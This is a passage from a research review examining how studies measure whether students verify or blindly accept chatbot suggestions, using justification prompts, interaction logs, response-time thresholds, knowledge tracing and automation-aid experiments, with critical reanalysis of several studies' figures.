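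Most of those 18 students made the right decision for a wrong reason, as Ines did. Their rule happened to work because the sound suggestion about theory supported the student's hypothesis and the flawed one often opposed it, so they are classified as checkers under the guessing model. A few may deserve more credit, because the flawed suggestion sometimes misapplied a theory, and a student who called it irrelevant may have noticed that.

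If we take the students' reasons for rejecting the theory at face value, we can also estimate that roughly 14 to 21 of the 64 students, or 22 to 33 per cent, noticed the real problem. Tao and colleagues list 45 reasons, and at least six students gave more than one, so at most 39 students rejected the theory. Of these, 14 detected the factual problem and 18 did not. The remaining students, seven at most, called the theory unnecessary or gave no specific reason, and may or may not have detected the problem. The model's estimate, which averages over all the suggestions, is 45 per cent.

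Not all of the 14 had checked, either. Some had looked for the theory or the journal, and others had compared the claim with what they knew about learning. Still others had only expressed doubt, for example by saying that the claim would "require further reading and investigation", which is sensible but does not yet test the suggestion.

Students did better when the flaw was in the logic. In 22 responses, they identified the error in the suggested interpretation of results. In 20, they said the unsuitable data source fell outside the topic or scope of the proposal, which was the actual problem with it. Coders therefore need to know the flaw to judge a reason, because "This doesn't fit my proposal" correctly explains what is wrong with an irrelevant data source but not what is wrong with an invented theory.

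Many other reasons reveal little. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", or on the principle that extra evidence is always good. Some repeated the benefits stated in the suggestion. Some students who rejected the flawed suggestions wrote "Not really necessary" about all of them. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that students who wrote this may have judged the suggestions carefully.

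Comparing students' reasons for decisions about flawed and sound suggestions could reduce this uncertainty. Tao and colleagues coded only the 256 reasons about flawed suggestions, because they thought the value of a sound suggestion depended too much on each student's aims. The students also wrote 256 reasons about sound suggestions. Researchers could use both sets to check whether students wrote a phrase such as "worth adding" as readily about flawed suggestions as about sound ones, which is the test suggested earlier for Lena's "it looks right".

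One limit of the coding is that the first author, who did most of it, knew where the flaws were. To avoid reading too much into the answers, they first coded them without looking at the proposals or the suggestions, then went back over the answers. Coding in this method is interpretive and does not require a second coder to agree, so the counts are best taken as approximate.

### More time, more suspicion, or better reasons

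Tao and colleagues are cautious about explaining why the request worked. Writing a reason takes time, and students who spend longer on a suggestion may notice more even if the writing itself doesn't help. Students who have to defend eight decisions may also take the request as a hint that some of the suggestions are deliberately wrong.

They argue against the second explanation by pointing out that students did not accept fewer sound suggestions. This rules out suspicion that makes students reject more of everything, but not suspicion that makes them read more closely. Closer reading would lower acceptance of flawed suggestions and leave acceptance of sound ones unchanged, which is what happened.

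Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally get from a current model. Tao and colleagues chose this proportion so that gaps in students' judgement would show up in a single session, and they say that only the difference between the groups is meaningful. The 65 and 41 per cent are not estimates of how often students accept bad advice elsewhere, and the same applies to the 16 and 45 per cent from the guessing model. A student who has already found two obvious errors in a list has good reason to check the rest, but she would seldom be in that position at home.

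The activity was ungraded, so students had little incentive to put effort into their explanations. Tao and colleagues think the effect might be larger in graded work. They also raise the possibility that the request mainly helps students who already know the subject, since students can only base their reasons on what they know or take the trouble to look up. Students took part anonymously, so the researchers had no earlier measure of their knowledge to test this with.

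Having to give reasons does not necessarily improve decisions in other settings. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe a simulation of fighting a forest fire in which people who explained their actions did worse than people who worked in silence. The students who judged writing suggestions, however, could take as long as they liked. Hertzum and Holmegaard also mention a known risk that asking for reasons pushes people towards the option that is easiest to defend. Some of the students who rejected the invented theory because it opposed their argument may have been doing this, since "It goes against my case" is quick to write and sounds like a better reason than "I have a feeling that this isn't real".

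### Prompts that tell students what to check

Some researchers ask questions to change how students think. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, studied questions that direct people's attention to their own thinking. Forty university students spent 25 minutes using Perplexity, a search tool that answers in prose and links to its sources, to research the effects of AI on education. All took notes in a window beside the tool, where one randomly chosen group also saw up to nine questions per session.

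The students believed that the questions came from the system, but they came from a researcher who was watching the students' screens. After Perplexity answered, the researcher might ask a student to consider how closely the answer matched what she had expected. If she paused, the researcher might ask whether anything was unclear and suggest that she explore the sources or ask a follow-up question.

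Students who received the questions explored more topics and asked deeper follow-up questions. They said the questions they received had helped them evaluate the tool's answers and consider perspectives they had overlooked. The benefit depended on their metacognitive flexibility, roughly their readiness to adapt how they were thinking.

This study is useful evidence that prompts can change what students do, but weak evidence about spontaneous checking. One of the prompts told students to ask follow-up questions, and the researchers then found more searching follow-up questions, so some students may just have been following instructions. The researcher could also send that prompt to students who had not been opening sources or asking follow-up questions on their own. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether students became better at telling good answers from bad ones.

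Unlike the written reasons, the design used by Singh and colleagues separates prompting from measuring. They recorded the screens of both groups as students worked silently, then replayed each student's recording, pausing at queries and clicks to ask about them. The group without prompts therefore shows what students did when nobody had asked them to reflect. Students might still invent explanations when they saw the recording, but the questions came too late to affect what they had done.

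### Choosing a comparison group

Researchers can't remove reactivity by asking more tactfully, but they can measure it. The essential comparison is with students who decide about the same suggestions in silence. It shows how much the request changed their decisions. It does not show why, and for that researchers need further groups:

| Comparison group | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Decides in silence | The whole effect of asking, from what students do anyway |
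| Writes as much about something that does not involve judging the suggestion | The effect of giving a reason, from the effect of spending more time |
| Reads a warning that some suggestions are flawed, and writes nothing | The effect of giving a reason, from the effect of being suspicious |
| Decides in silence, then answers an unexpected question | The reasons for decisions, from the influence of being asked for reasons |

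Tao and colleagues propose the second of these as a follow-up, though they note that it would make the task less natural. Suppose that students who write something unrelated to the merits of each suggestion accept 55 per cent of the flawed ones. Extra time would then account for 10 of the 24 points by which acceptance fell, and having to give a reason for the other 14. The meaning of this comparison depends on the writing task, because summarising a suggestion requires students to read it and describing their weekend plans does not. If summarising reduced acceptance as much as justifying did, careful reading would be enough to explain the effect.

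The last group in the table is the most useful for finding out how students normally decide. They judge all the suggestions, and the software locks their decisions before they get a surprise question about one or two of those decisions, chosen at random. The question can't have influenced those decisions, though the students may have forgotten their reasons or may make up better ones. Asking during the task would help their memory, but after the first question students would expect more and may decide differently.

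Even without a comparison group, reasons collected during the task can help set an upper limit on how many students would check unasked. If asking makes students check more, the share who would check unasked is no higher than the share who check when asked. Taken at face value, the words of Tao and colleagues' students show that at most a third recognised that the invented theory was factually suspect, even though the students had to justify their decisions and had read a warning about mistakes. They would probably have done no better if no one had asked for reasons. A high rate of checking when asked would not show that students check unasked, because a student who checks a reference when she has to write about it may never do so on her own.

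## How verification and guessing are inferred from logged events

Asking students for reasons can make them more careful, a problem that interaction logs largely avoid. But logs record only events such as clicks, edits and pastes, so researchers have to decide which of these count as a check. Research on testing, tutoring software and industrial automation has involved similar decisions and shows how they can go wrong.

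### From an event to a claim

Most events that look like signs of checking, or of its absence, also have other explanations:

| Logged event | What a researcher might infer | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message to the chatbot | The student is questioning the suggestion | She wants a shorter version |
| Edit to the suggested text or code | She understood it and adapted it | She is disguising a copy |
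| Paste | She accepted it whole | She pasted it in order to test it |
| Test run | She checked that it works | She always clicks "run" |
| Opened source | She compared the suggestion with the source | She opened the page and didn't read it |
| Pause | She was reading or thinking | She was looking at her phone |
| Undone change | She tried the suggestion and rejected it | She pressed the wrong key |

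Other measures can make one interpretation of logged events more likely. Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people more willing to accept incorrect answers, and Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations have also reduced follow-up questions. We would expect this pattern if follow-up questions were a form of checking, but the explanations may also have answered questions people would otherwise have asked.

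A log indicator combines an event with a time window, a threshold and a claim. For example, a researcher might infer that a student verified a suggestion (the claim) if she ran her program (the event) at least once (the threshold) between seeing the suggestion and submitting her work (the window). With a longer window, the researcher may count a run that concerned something else. With a threshold of two runs, the rule would exclude students who needed only one. A computer can apply the event, window and threshold without judgement, but the claim that the student verified the suggestion needs evidence.

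### Two logs that end in the same decision

Suppose two students, Nadia and Tom, have each written a program that should print the largest number in a list. Both programs start with zero as the largest number so far, so they print zero if every number is negative. A chatbot suggests starting with the first number in the list instead. The suggestion is correct, and both students use it.

| Time since the suggestion appeared | Nadia | Tom |
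|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | | Pastes the suggested line |
| 7 seconds | | Submits the program |
| 19 seconds | Pastes the suggested line | |
| 31 seconds | Runs the program | |
| 40 seconds | Changes a variable name | |
| 46 seconds | Submits the program | |

By the rule above, Nadia verified the suggestion and Tom did not. Tom would also count as guessing under a second rule, which covers anyone who pastes a suggestion within five seconds.

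But Tom may have understood the fix better than Nadia did. He may have already noticed the zero, worked out the new line, and asked the chatbot only to be sure. Three seconds would then be enough to see that the chatbot's line matched his. This would be independent agreement, and his log might contain evidence of it, such as an earlier message asking whether the zero was the problem. The rule misses that message because it counts only events after the suggestion appears.

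Nadia's test may have been worthless, because if she ran the program on the list 3, 8, 5 from the assignment sheet, it would have printed 8 with or without the fix. Renaming a variable doesn't show that she understood the code either, because students also rename variables to make copied code look like their own.

A stricter rule would count only runs on a list of negative numbers. Researchers would have to record the student's input and work out beforehand which tests could expose a flaw. Even then, they wouldn't know whether Nadia looked at the result. A longer log could help by showing what she does when a run fails. If she submits her program after nine in ten successful runs and after eight in ten failed ones, her test results hardly affect her decisions. This comparison would describe her habits rather than any particular decision.

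### Answers too fast to have been read

Some people click through a test without reading the questions when it doesn't count towards anything. Testing specialists call an answer a *rapid guess* if it comes sooner than anyone could reasonably have read the question and worked out a response, and they call slower answers *solution behaviour*. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong used this distinction to measure each test taker's effort as the share of questions on which she took longer than a set threshold. Someone who exceeds the threshold on 36 of 40 questions scores 0.9.

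Wise (2017), reviewing this research in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, treats very short response times as a sign of disengagement, whether or not the test has consequences for the test taker. When a test does have consequences, people often guess quickly because they are running out of time, so a fast answer is better evidence that someone didn't work through the question than of why. Slow answers are harder to interpret, because a person who looks out of the window for a minute and then picks an option at random is still counted as showing solution behaviour.

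Researchers set the threshold in several ways. They can use the same number of seconds for every question or allow more time for longer questions. They can also plot the response times, which often form a peak of fast guesses and a broader peak of considered answers, and choose a point between the peaks by eye. Or they can fit a statistical model that treats the times as a mixture of two groups. When researchers compared these four methods on a low-stakes test, they found only minor differences in the results.

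The choice of time cutoff matters more when decisions made with and without reading the suggestion overlap in how long they take. Suppose that students make 1,000 decisions about AI suggestions, 300 of them without reading the suggestion. They make half of those 300 within three seconds, three-quarters within five and 95 per cent within ten. They make 1 per cent of the other 700 within three seconds, 6 per cent within five and 30 per cent within ten.

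| Threshold | Decisions classed as guesses | Of these, suggestions the student had read | Unread suggestions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 157 | 7 (4%) | 150 |
| 5 seconds | 267 | 42 (16%) | 75 |
| 10 seconds | 495 | 210 (42%) | 15 |

Depending on the threshold, the estimated share of guesses is 16, 27 or 50 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent. A low threshold suits a researcher who wants to be confident that each response she identifies is a guess. If she wants to find nearly all the guesses and can examine doubtful cases another way, a high threshold is better. Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can make guessing look rare or common.

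Response times can also improve test scoring. In *An Application of Item Response Time*, Wise and DeMars (2006) proposed a model that gives rapid guesses a fixed chance of being right regardless of ability, so they don't affect the estimate of a person's ability. The model fitted real and simulated data containing rapid guesses better than a standard model that ignored response time. Its ability estimates also agreed better with other measures.

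Researchers need to adjust response-time thresholds from testing before applying them to AI suggestions. A test taker first sees the question when the clock starts, so she can hardly have worked out an answer she gives at once. A student who asks a chatbot for help has usually been thinking about the problem already and, like Tom, may only need to compare the suggestion with an answer she has in mind. Fast acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of guessing than a fast test answer, unless the suggestion is too long to read in that time.

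A suggestion's length can give a rough minimum for the time needed to read it. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word suggestion takes 15 seconds. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who did not have to give reasons and accepted all eight suggestions took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion. At that reading speed, they had time to read about 26 words of each.

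Planted errors are a better test of the threshold. On a four-option multiple-choice test, rapid guesses should be right about a quarter of the time. Similarly, students who decide within the threshold should accept sound and flawed AI suggestions equally often. If they accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 60 per cent of the flawed ones, some of them probably knew or noticed something, and either the threshold is too high or the errors are visible at a glance.

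### Guesses and slips in tutoring software

Some tutoring programs choose a student's exercises by estimating what she has learned so far. Many of them use *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which updates the probability that she has a particular skill after each answer. The method allows for a *guess*, a right answer from a student who lacks the skill, and a *slip*, a wrong answer from one who has it. Let *L* be the probability that she has the skill before she answers, *G* the probability that a student without the skill answers correctly, and *S* the probability that a student with it answers wrongly. The probability that a correct answer was a guess is then

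(1 − *L*)*G* / [(1 − *L*)*G* + *L*(1 − *S*)].

Suppose *L* is 0.4, *G* is 0.3 and *S* is 0.1. Of every 100 students, 60 lack the skill, and 18 of those guess correctly. The other 40 have the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. So 18 of the 54 correct answers, or one-third, are guesses.

If students start with the same estimate, this calculation gives each of their correct answers the same one-third chance of being a guess. In a 2008 paper on *contextual estimation*, Baker, Corbett and Aleven distinguished between such answers by also using the student's next two attempts at the same skill. (Their *Erratum* corrects a small error that appears in three of the paper's formulas.) In the example, the chance that her earlier correct answer was a guess rises from 33 to 96 per cent if she gets both of these wrong and falls to 5 per cent if she gets both right, assuming she learns nothing in between.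 Baker and colleagues then trained a model to identify likely guesses from features of the answer itself, such as how long the student took, so that the program would not have to wait for her later answers.

The method predicted students' next answers in the software better than a fixed guess rate did, but later research suggested that the original version was worse at predicting scores on a test outside the software. Predicting a student's next answer well therefore does not by itself show that a model has correctly identified her guesses.

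Very different guess rates can also fit the same results. Another researcher might assume that 55 per cent of the students in the example have the skill and that those without it guess correctly only 10 per cent of the time. With the same slip rate, she would also expect 54 per cent of answers to be correct. If students learn at the same speed in both versions, both also predict the same average success on every later exercise. Yet in her version only one correct answer in 12 is a guess, compared with one in three in the first. The order of right and wrong answers within each student's record helps to choose between the versions, but software that fits these models often finds several solutions that fit about equally well but have very different guess rates.

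Access to a chatbot makes the problem worse. Suppose that the 60 students who lack the skill copy answers from a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, while the 40 who have the skill still work alone and also get 90 per cent right. Students without the skill now give 54 of the 90 correct answers, or 60 per cent. Because they also make up 60 per cent of all the students, the software can no longer use a correct answer to infer whether a student has the skill.

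Knowledge tracing also uses "guess" differently from this report. A student who can't write a piece of code may still test the chatbot's version on several cases before accepting it. Knowledge tracing counts her correct answer as a guess because she lacks the skill, even though she verified the suggestion. The method can help estimate what students know, but researchers need a separate indicator of how students decide to accept a suggestion.

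### What operators looked at before following advice

Research on automation comes closer to recording the checks themselves. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students operate a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault. The operator had to order the right repair and could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The program hid each reading until the operator clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the log recorded every look at the data.

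Manzey and colleagues used these clicks to calculate two measures of how much an operator had checked before ordering a repair. The first was the share of all useful readings that she opened. The second, stricter measure covered only the readings she needed to confirm or refute the diagnosis without ambiguity, so if a fault required four readings and she opened three, she scored 75 per cent. For the most complex faults, she also had to try two control actions and watch what happened. Manzey and colleagues worked out the necessary steps in advance, and Nadia's test run would need the same kind of analysis. They credit the approach to an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008).

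Another measure was the time from the alarm to the first repair order. This is a much less precise indicator because it includes any time the operator spent hesitating or doing other tasks.

In the first experiment, 42 people used the aid after training for hours and passing a test on the system. They had been told explicitly that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row. Over that period, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. They still completed 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks, so by the stricter measure they were careful users of automation.

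Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 14 people who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not too hard to identify. The share of necessary readings opened did not differ significantly between those who caught the error and those who missed it.

Operators who caught the error began spending longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. The two groups had worked at the same pace until then. Noticing the contradiction may have caused the operators to slow down, rather than the reverse. Either way, a change from an operator's usual pace was more informative here than the number of readings opened.

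To find out what operators had taken in, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 people. They stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the person had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven people had followed the wrong advice:

| What the log and the questions showed | People |
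|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all, reported the contradiction and followed the advice anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and think that these operators kept checking out of routine but no longer paid attention. Some of them may instead have noticed the low flow, forgotten it within moments, and inferred from the diagnosis what they must have seen. The questions can't show which explanation is right, but in either case the readings these people opened did not influence their decision as they should have. Four people are too few to estimate how common this is, but these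 cases show that someone can leave a complete record of a check and be unable to say correctly what she found.

By contrast, 73 of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis could recall all the readings they had checked. It may therefore be useful to ask students briefly what they found, as well as logging their checks.

Experiencing an error affected how much people checked. In a comparison of two groups in the second experiment, operators who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start later opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent among those who had not. Across all 88 people, those who had met the early error were also less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44). However, this extra care may apply only to the part of the system that failed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process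 Control*, found that people who had experienced missed alarms became more careful about the alarm but did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. A researcher would therefore need separate indicators for care about alarms and checking of diagnoses. Similarly, a student who has met one invented reference may start checking that references exist but still accept whatever the chatbot writes about their contents.

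Researchers now use similar records to study people who search for information with chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured how much participants kept talking to the chatbot, how many of its links they opened and how many other websites they visited. Across six questions, 82 people consulted other websites every time and 63 never did, with fewer in between, so an average would describe hardly any of them. The researchers conclude that fact-checking is a personal choice. If so, a visit to another website may reflect a person's habits more than doubt about a particular answer. Like the operators' clicks, the visit also does not show what the person learned from the page.

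### Silent checks and empty checks

A log indicator can miss a real check (a *false negative*) or count one that never happened (a *false positive*). Tom's case is a false negative if he compared the chatbot's line with his own. Nadia's is a false positive if she ran the program out of habit. The cases of the four operators who could not report what they had seen are also false positives if opening a reading is counted as testing the advice against it.

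Silent checks are probably common when students work with text. A student who compares a suggestion with what she learned last week leaves no trace in the log except the time it takes. Researchers who have to classify her anyway may take the lack of events to mean that she did not think about the suggestion. For example, *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes a student who reads the chatbot's response and moves on as passive. The simulation avoided most of this problem by hiding the readings, because operators could not compare the diagnosis with data they had not opened. Few learning tasks work like this, because even if a teacher hid the lecture notes behind a button, students could still check a suggestion against what they remember.

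*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources, because people who rely heavily on an AI and verify little may be overrelying on it even if their results look appropriate. The recommendation is sensible, but researchers should be careful with it. Tracking would help to identify students who accept all of a chatbot's answers without reading them when the answers happen to be right, but it would also pick out students who know the subject well and don't need to open a source.

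Missed checks and false detections can partly cancel out in a total. Suppose that students check 40 of 100 suggestions. An indicator detects 60 per cent of these checks and wrongly records a check for 20 per cent of the other suggestions. It counts 24 real checks and 12 false ones, a total of 36. That is close to 40, but a third of the checks it counts did not happen, and it misses 16 that did. A researcher could use this total for the group and still be badly wrong about individual decisions.

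These errors also make groups look more alike than they are. With the same indicator, a class that checks 10 per cent of its suggestions appears to check 24 per cent, and a class that checks 80 per cent appears to check 52 per cent. A true difference of 70 percentage points is therefore measured as 28.

This shrinkage is predictable only if the error rates are the same in both classes. If a teacher tells one class to run every program before submitting it, students who used to trace the code in their heads will now leave a record of a check, and others will click "run" and ignore the output. The indicator will rise sharply even if nobody checks more carefully than before.

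### Idle time, other devices and the clock

Even a well-chosen indicator depends on what the software can record. A student who leaves her desk for half an hour may appear to have spent that time thinking about a suggestion. If her five decision times are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 1,800 seconds, the average is 382 seconds. Without the longest, it is 27.5 seconds. Researchers often drop such gaps, but the student may have spent that half-hour reading the relevant chapter of a textbook. Using the median limits the effect of a single gap, though it can't show what she was doing.

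Software that records only its own window will also miss a search on a phone, a calculation on paper or a question to a friend. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) deals with part of this by logging whether participants followed the AI's links and whether they searched the internet independently. It also asked them which resources they had used. If a participant reports a search that isn't in the log, the log may be incomplete because she used another device, or she may be claiming a check she never made.

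Decision times depend on when the software starts timing. Many chatbots display their answers gradually, so a student can begin reading before the text is complete. If an answer takes 12 seconds to appear and she accepts it three seconds later, her decision time is 15 seconds when counted from the first word but three when counted from the last. With a five-second threshold, her decision would count as a rapid guess only if timing started at the last word. If several suggestions appear together, as in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, the total time can't show how long the student spent on each, and she may have read two closely and skipped the rest.

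## What logs of students using chatbots have found

Most researchers who log students' conversations with chatbots record what the students asked for and what they did with the responses, but not whether the responses were right. Such a log can show that a student pasted in code unchanged, but not that she made a lucky guess, because nobody has established whether using the code was correct.

The gap partly reflects what the researchers want to know. Jin and colleagues distinguish research on critical thinking, which concerns whether learners notice incorrect AI output, from research on self-regulation, which concerns how learners set goals, monitor their progress and decide what help they need. They place *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* by Li and colleagues (2025), an analysis of chatbot errors and learning, in the first group and their own work in the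 second. Most of the classroom studies below also focus on self-regulation. Only one of them, a field study of quizzes, labelled the chatbot's answers as right or wrong.

### Quiz conversations sorted by whether the chatbot was right

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations between ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 182 students at an American university. The students were taking courses in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. They normally practised quiz problems in groups led by a fellow student, but ChatGPT took that student's place for the first half-hour of sessions in three weeks of autumn 2023. Each conversation concerned one quiz problem, and teaching assistants marked the final answers.

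A newer model, GPT-4o, then labelled each conversation. It judged whether the chatbot's information was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, and whether the student followed it. Combined with the marks, the labels give these counts:

| Chatbot's response | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
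|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Incorrect | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Zheng and colleagues report that students failed after ignoring correct, relevant advice in 46 conversations and after following incorrect advice in 13. They conclude that students did not rely on the AI too much and "critically thought" about the problems.

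The counts don't support this conclusion. The chatbot was correct in 259 of the 315 conversations, so students had far more chances to ignore correct information than to follow incorrect information. If they had decided at random, following the chatbot 52 per cent of the time (their actual overall rate), we would expect them to ignore correct information in 125 conversations and follow incorrect information in 29. The actual numbers were 126 and 30.

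The result for discrimination is consistent with this. Students followed the chatbot in 51 per cent of the conversations in which it was correct and 54 per cent of those in which it was incorrect, a difference of minus 2 points. Under the guessing model, this would mean that no students checked the chatbot's suggestions.

That reading is too harsh, because a response that doesn't address the question gives a student little to follow. Without the 47 correct but irrelevant responses, students followed 62 per cent of the correct ones, and the gap between the rates for correct and incorrect responses rises to 8 points. But Zheng and colleagues classify every incorrect response as irrelevant, so we can't separate the off-topic ones from the rest of the 56 incorrect responses. If eight were off topic and students ignored all eight, they would have followed about 62 per cent of the remaining incorrect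 responses too. With so few incorrect responses, chance alone could also shift the gap by about 15 points in either direction. The conversations therefore give no good evidence that students could tell correct responses from incorrect ones, though they may have had some ability to.

The meaning of the labels is also uncertain. GPT-4o judged whether the chatbot had correctly answered the student's own question, but that question might be only one step towards solving the quiz problem. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and received it, but then answered the quiz problem with 100/20 instead of 100/293, apparently because they used the temperature in degrees Celsius instead of kelvin. Zheng and colleagues put this conversation in a category for students who followed correct advice and still failed, yet they wrote in explaining the example that the student did not follow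 the advice.

Students who followed incorrect information from the chatbot got 17 of 30 problems right (57 per cent), while those who followed correct and relevant information got 65 of 131 right (50 per cent). The difference could easily be chance, but if "followed" meant that a student had adopted the chatbot's solution, following correct information should have led to a much higher share of right answers.

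GPT-4o classified whether a student had followed the chatbot by comparing the conversation with the final answer. Its written instructions include the caveat that this is hard to judge "without students' thinking process". Zheng and colleagues did not use first answers because learners often consult a chatbot before they have one. As a result, a student who reached the chatbot's answer independently may be counted as having followed it.

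Zheng and colleagues call the 17 cases in which students followed incorrect information and still got the problem right "serendipitous success". Following incorrect information is a wrong decision even if the final answer is right, so these cases don't count as lucky guesses here. Some of these students may have noticed the error and repaired it. Any lucky guesses would be among the 133 conversations in which students followed correct information and the 26 in which they did not follow incorrect information, but the labels don't show which ones they are.

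The logs were more useful for predicting whether students would follow the chatbot than for explaining why. In 78 per cent of test conversations, the best of several statistical models correctly predicted whether the student was labelled as having followed the chatbot, compared with 52 per cent for always predicting "followed". Students were more likely to follow the chatbot if they had worded their question much like the quiz problem, and also if they had spent longer on the task. The link with time needs explaining if a long time is treated as a sign of scrutiny. The wording effect may come partly from the labelling, because a student who submits the whole problem gets a whole solution, which is easy to match with a final answer.

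### What students did with a programming chatbot's responses

Jin and colleagues developed RelianceScope, a scheme that covers both how students ask for help and how they use the response. They tried it in a web programming course, where students had 20 minutes to build a to-do list with Vue.js, a toolkit for interactive web pages. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, had access to a model solution and the student's code, and was instructed not to give away the answer code at once. The software saved the code whenever a student sent a message and three seconds after each new change. It made an extra record if a single edit exceeded two characters, as a paste usually would.

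The data from 79 students include 1,362 messages and 2,708 records of code edits. Jin and colleagues divided them into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge, and gave every segment one code for asking and one for using:

| Mode | Asking for help | Using the response |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pastes in the instructions or asks for general help | Copies the response, retypes it, or reads it and moves on |
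| Active | Asks about a specific error or concept | Corrects her own work, changes names or sample data, or asks for clarification |
| Constructive | Asks for a hint or an example, or tests an idea of her own | Experiments with the code or writes her own |

Students were passive in both respects in 44 per cent of segments, but this figure is not an estimate of how often they guessed. In 46 of these roughly 188 segments, students pasted the instructions into the chat and the response into their code. The rest are more varied and may include silent checks. Students can also be labelled active without checking, as Nadia would be for renaming a variable.

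Two other choices probably lowered the passive share. When a segment showed signs of several modes, coders chose the least passive. Jin and colleagues also dropped 11 logs in which students had pasted code from outside, presumably from another chatbot. If each of those students had produced as many segments as the others, and all those segments had been passive, the share would have been about 51 per cent. The researchers had little choice because they couldn't see the outside conversations, but students who avoid the logged chatbot may well be the ones who check least.

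A pre-test gave some indication of what students could have checked from memory. In about 37 per cent of all segments, the topic was central to the exercise and the student had shown on the pre-test that she knew it. Students' patterns of asking and using did not differ significantly between central topics they knew and those they didn't. Jin and colleagues find this worrying, because students could have saved their effort for unfamiliar material.

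But students who knew a topic may have recognised correct code and pasted it to save typing, while the others may have just trusted that the code was correct. The pre-test makes recognition more plausible for students who knew the topic, but it had only one multiple-choice question per topic, which is too few to confirm this.

Jin and colleagues also used the nine combinations of codes to predict scores on a ten-question post-test, taking account of pre-test scores and the number of segments. These are the coefficients, in points on the post-test per segment:

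| | Passive use | Active use | Constructive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive request** | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.37* |
| **Active request** | −0.62* | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| **Constructive request** | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.15 |

Only the two marked with an asterisk were statistically significant. Students scored lower the more often they asked a specific question and then used the response passively, and higher the more often they made a general request and then wrote their own code. Jin and colleagues suggest that how students use a response may matter more for learning than how they ask for it, but they decline to draw a firm conclusion.

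Their caution is justified. If passive use were harmful in itself, its three coefficients should all be negative, but the coefficient for the most common pattern, passive in both respects, is close to zero, and another is positive. With nine patterns to test, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would appear significant by chance. The interval for the positive result (0.04 to 0.70) only just excludes zero. The post-test repeated the pre-test's questions, and the average score rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences between students.

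The researchers did not record whether the chatbot's responses were correct. The chatbot could consult the model solution, so it was probably right most of the time, and most students who copied from it probably made a correct decision. The study can't show how many of those decisions were lucky.

### When "verification" means asking the chatbot

Several studies from 2026 relate students' logged behaviour to their marks. They, too, do not establish whether the chatbot was right. Their codes for verification often apply to students who ask the chatbot to check something rather than students who check its answers.

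Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, studied 112 German pupils aged 14 and 15 who used a chatbot to prepare for a test of mathematical modelling, the use of mathematics to solve real-world problems. The pupils took short tests without AI before and after using the chatbot. Of the 880 messages about the task, 82 per cent were requests for help and only 2 per cent were explicit evaluations of the chatbot's response or the pupil's own progress.

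Of the requests, 28 per cent were for a procedure, 26 per cent for an explanation of a concept, 24 per cent for an answer, and 22 per cent for verification, in which pupils asked the chatbot to confirm their own reasoning or answer. Abdelghani and colleagues grouped requests for verification with requests for answers because both leave the chatbot to decide what is correct. They don't regard either kind as bad in itself.

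The overall mix of messages was little help in predicting later performance. Pre-test scores explained about 16 per cent of the variation in post-test scores. This rose to only 18 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance, when the analysis also included the share of requests for understanding, the share of messages about planning or monitoring, total chat time and average time spent viewing responses. Evidently, pupils who kept a response on screen for longer did not always learn more from it.

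Pupils who moved during the session towards asking for concepts and procedures did better on the post-test than those who moved towards asking for answers and confirmation. Each additional standard deviation of shift towards concepts and procedures was associated with a post-test score 0.29 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.49). On average, pupils moved towards asking for answers and confirmation.

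The result depends on very few messages per pupil. Abdelghani and colleagues scored each half of the session as the share of requests for understanding minus the share for answers or confirmation. If a pupil made four requests in each half, replacing one request for an answer with one about a concept would change her score by 0.5, when the standard deviation across pupils was 0.64. The researchers also required at least six messages about the task, and the average pupil sent about eight, so some may have asked for quick confirmations near the end to reach the minimum. Pupils who were understanding the material well may also have found deeper questions to ask, in which case the change in requests was a sign of learning and not its cause.

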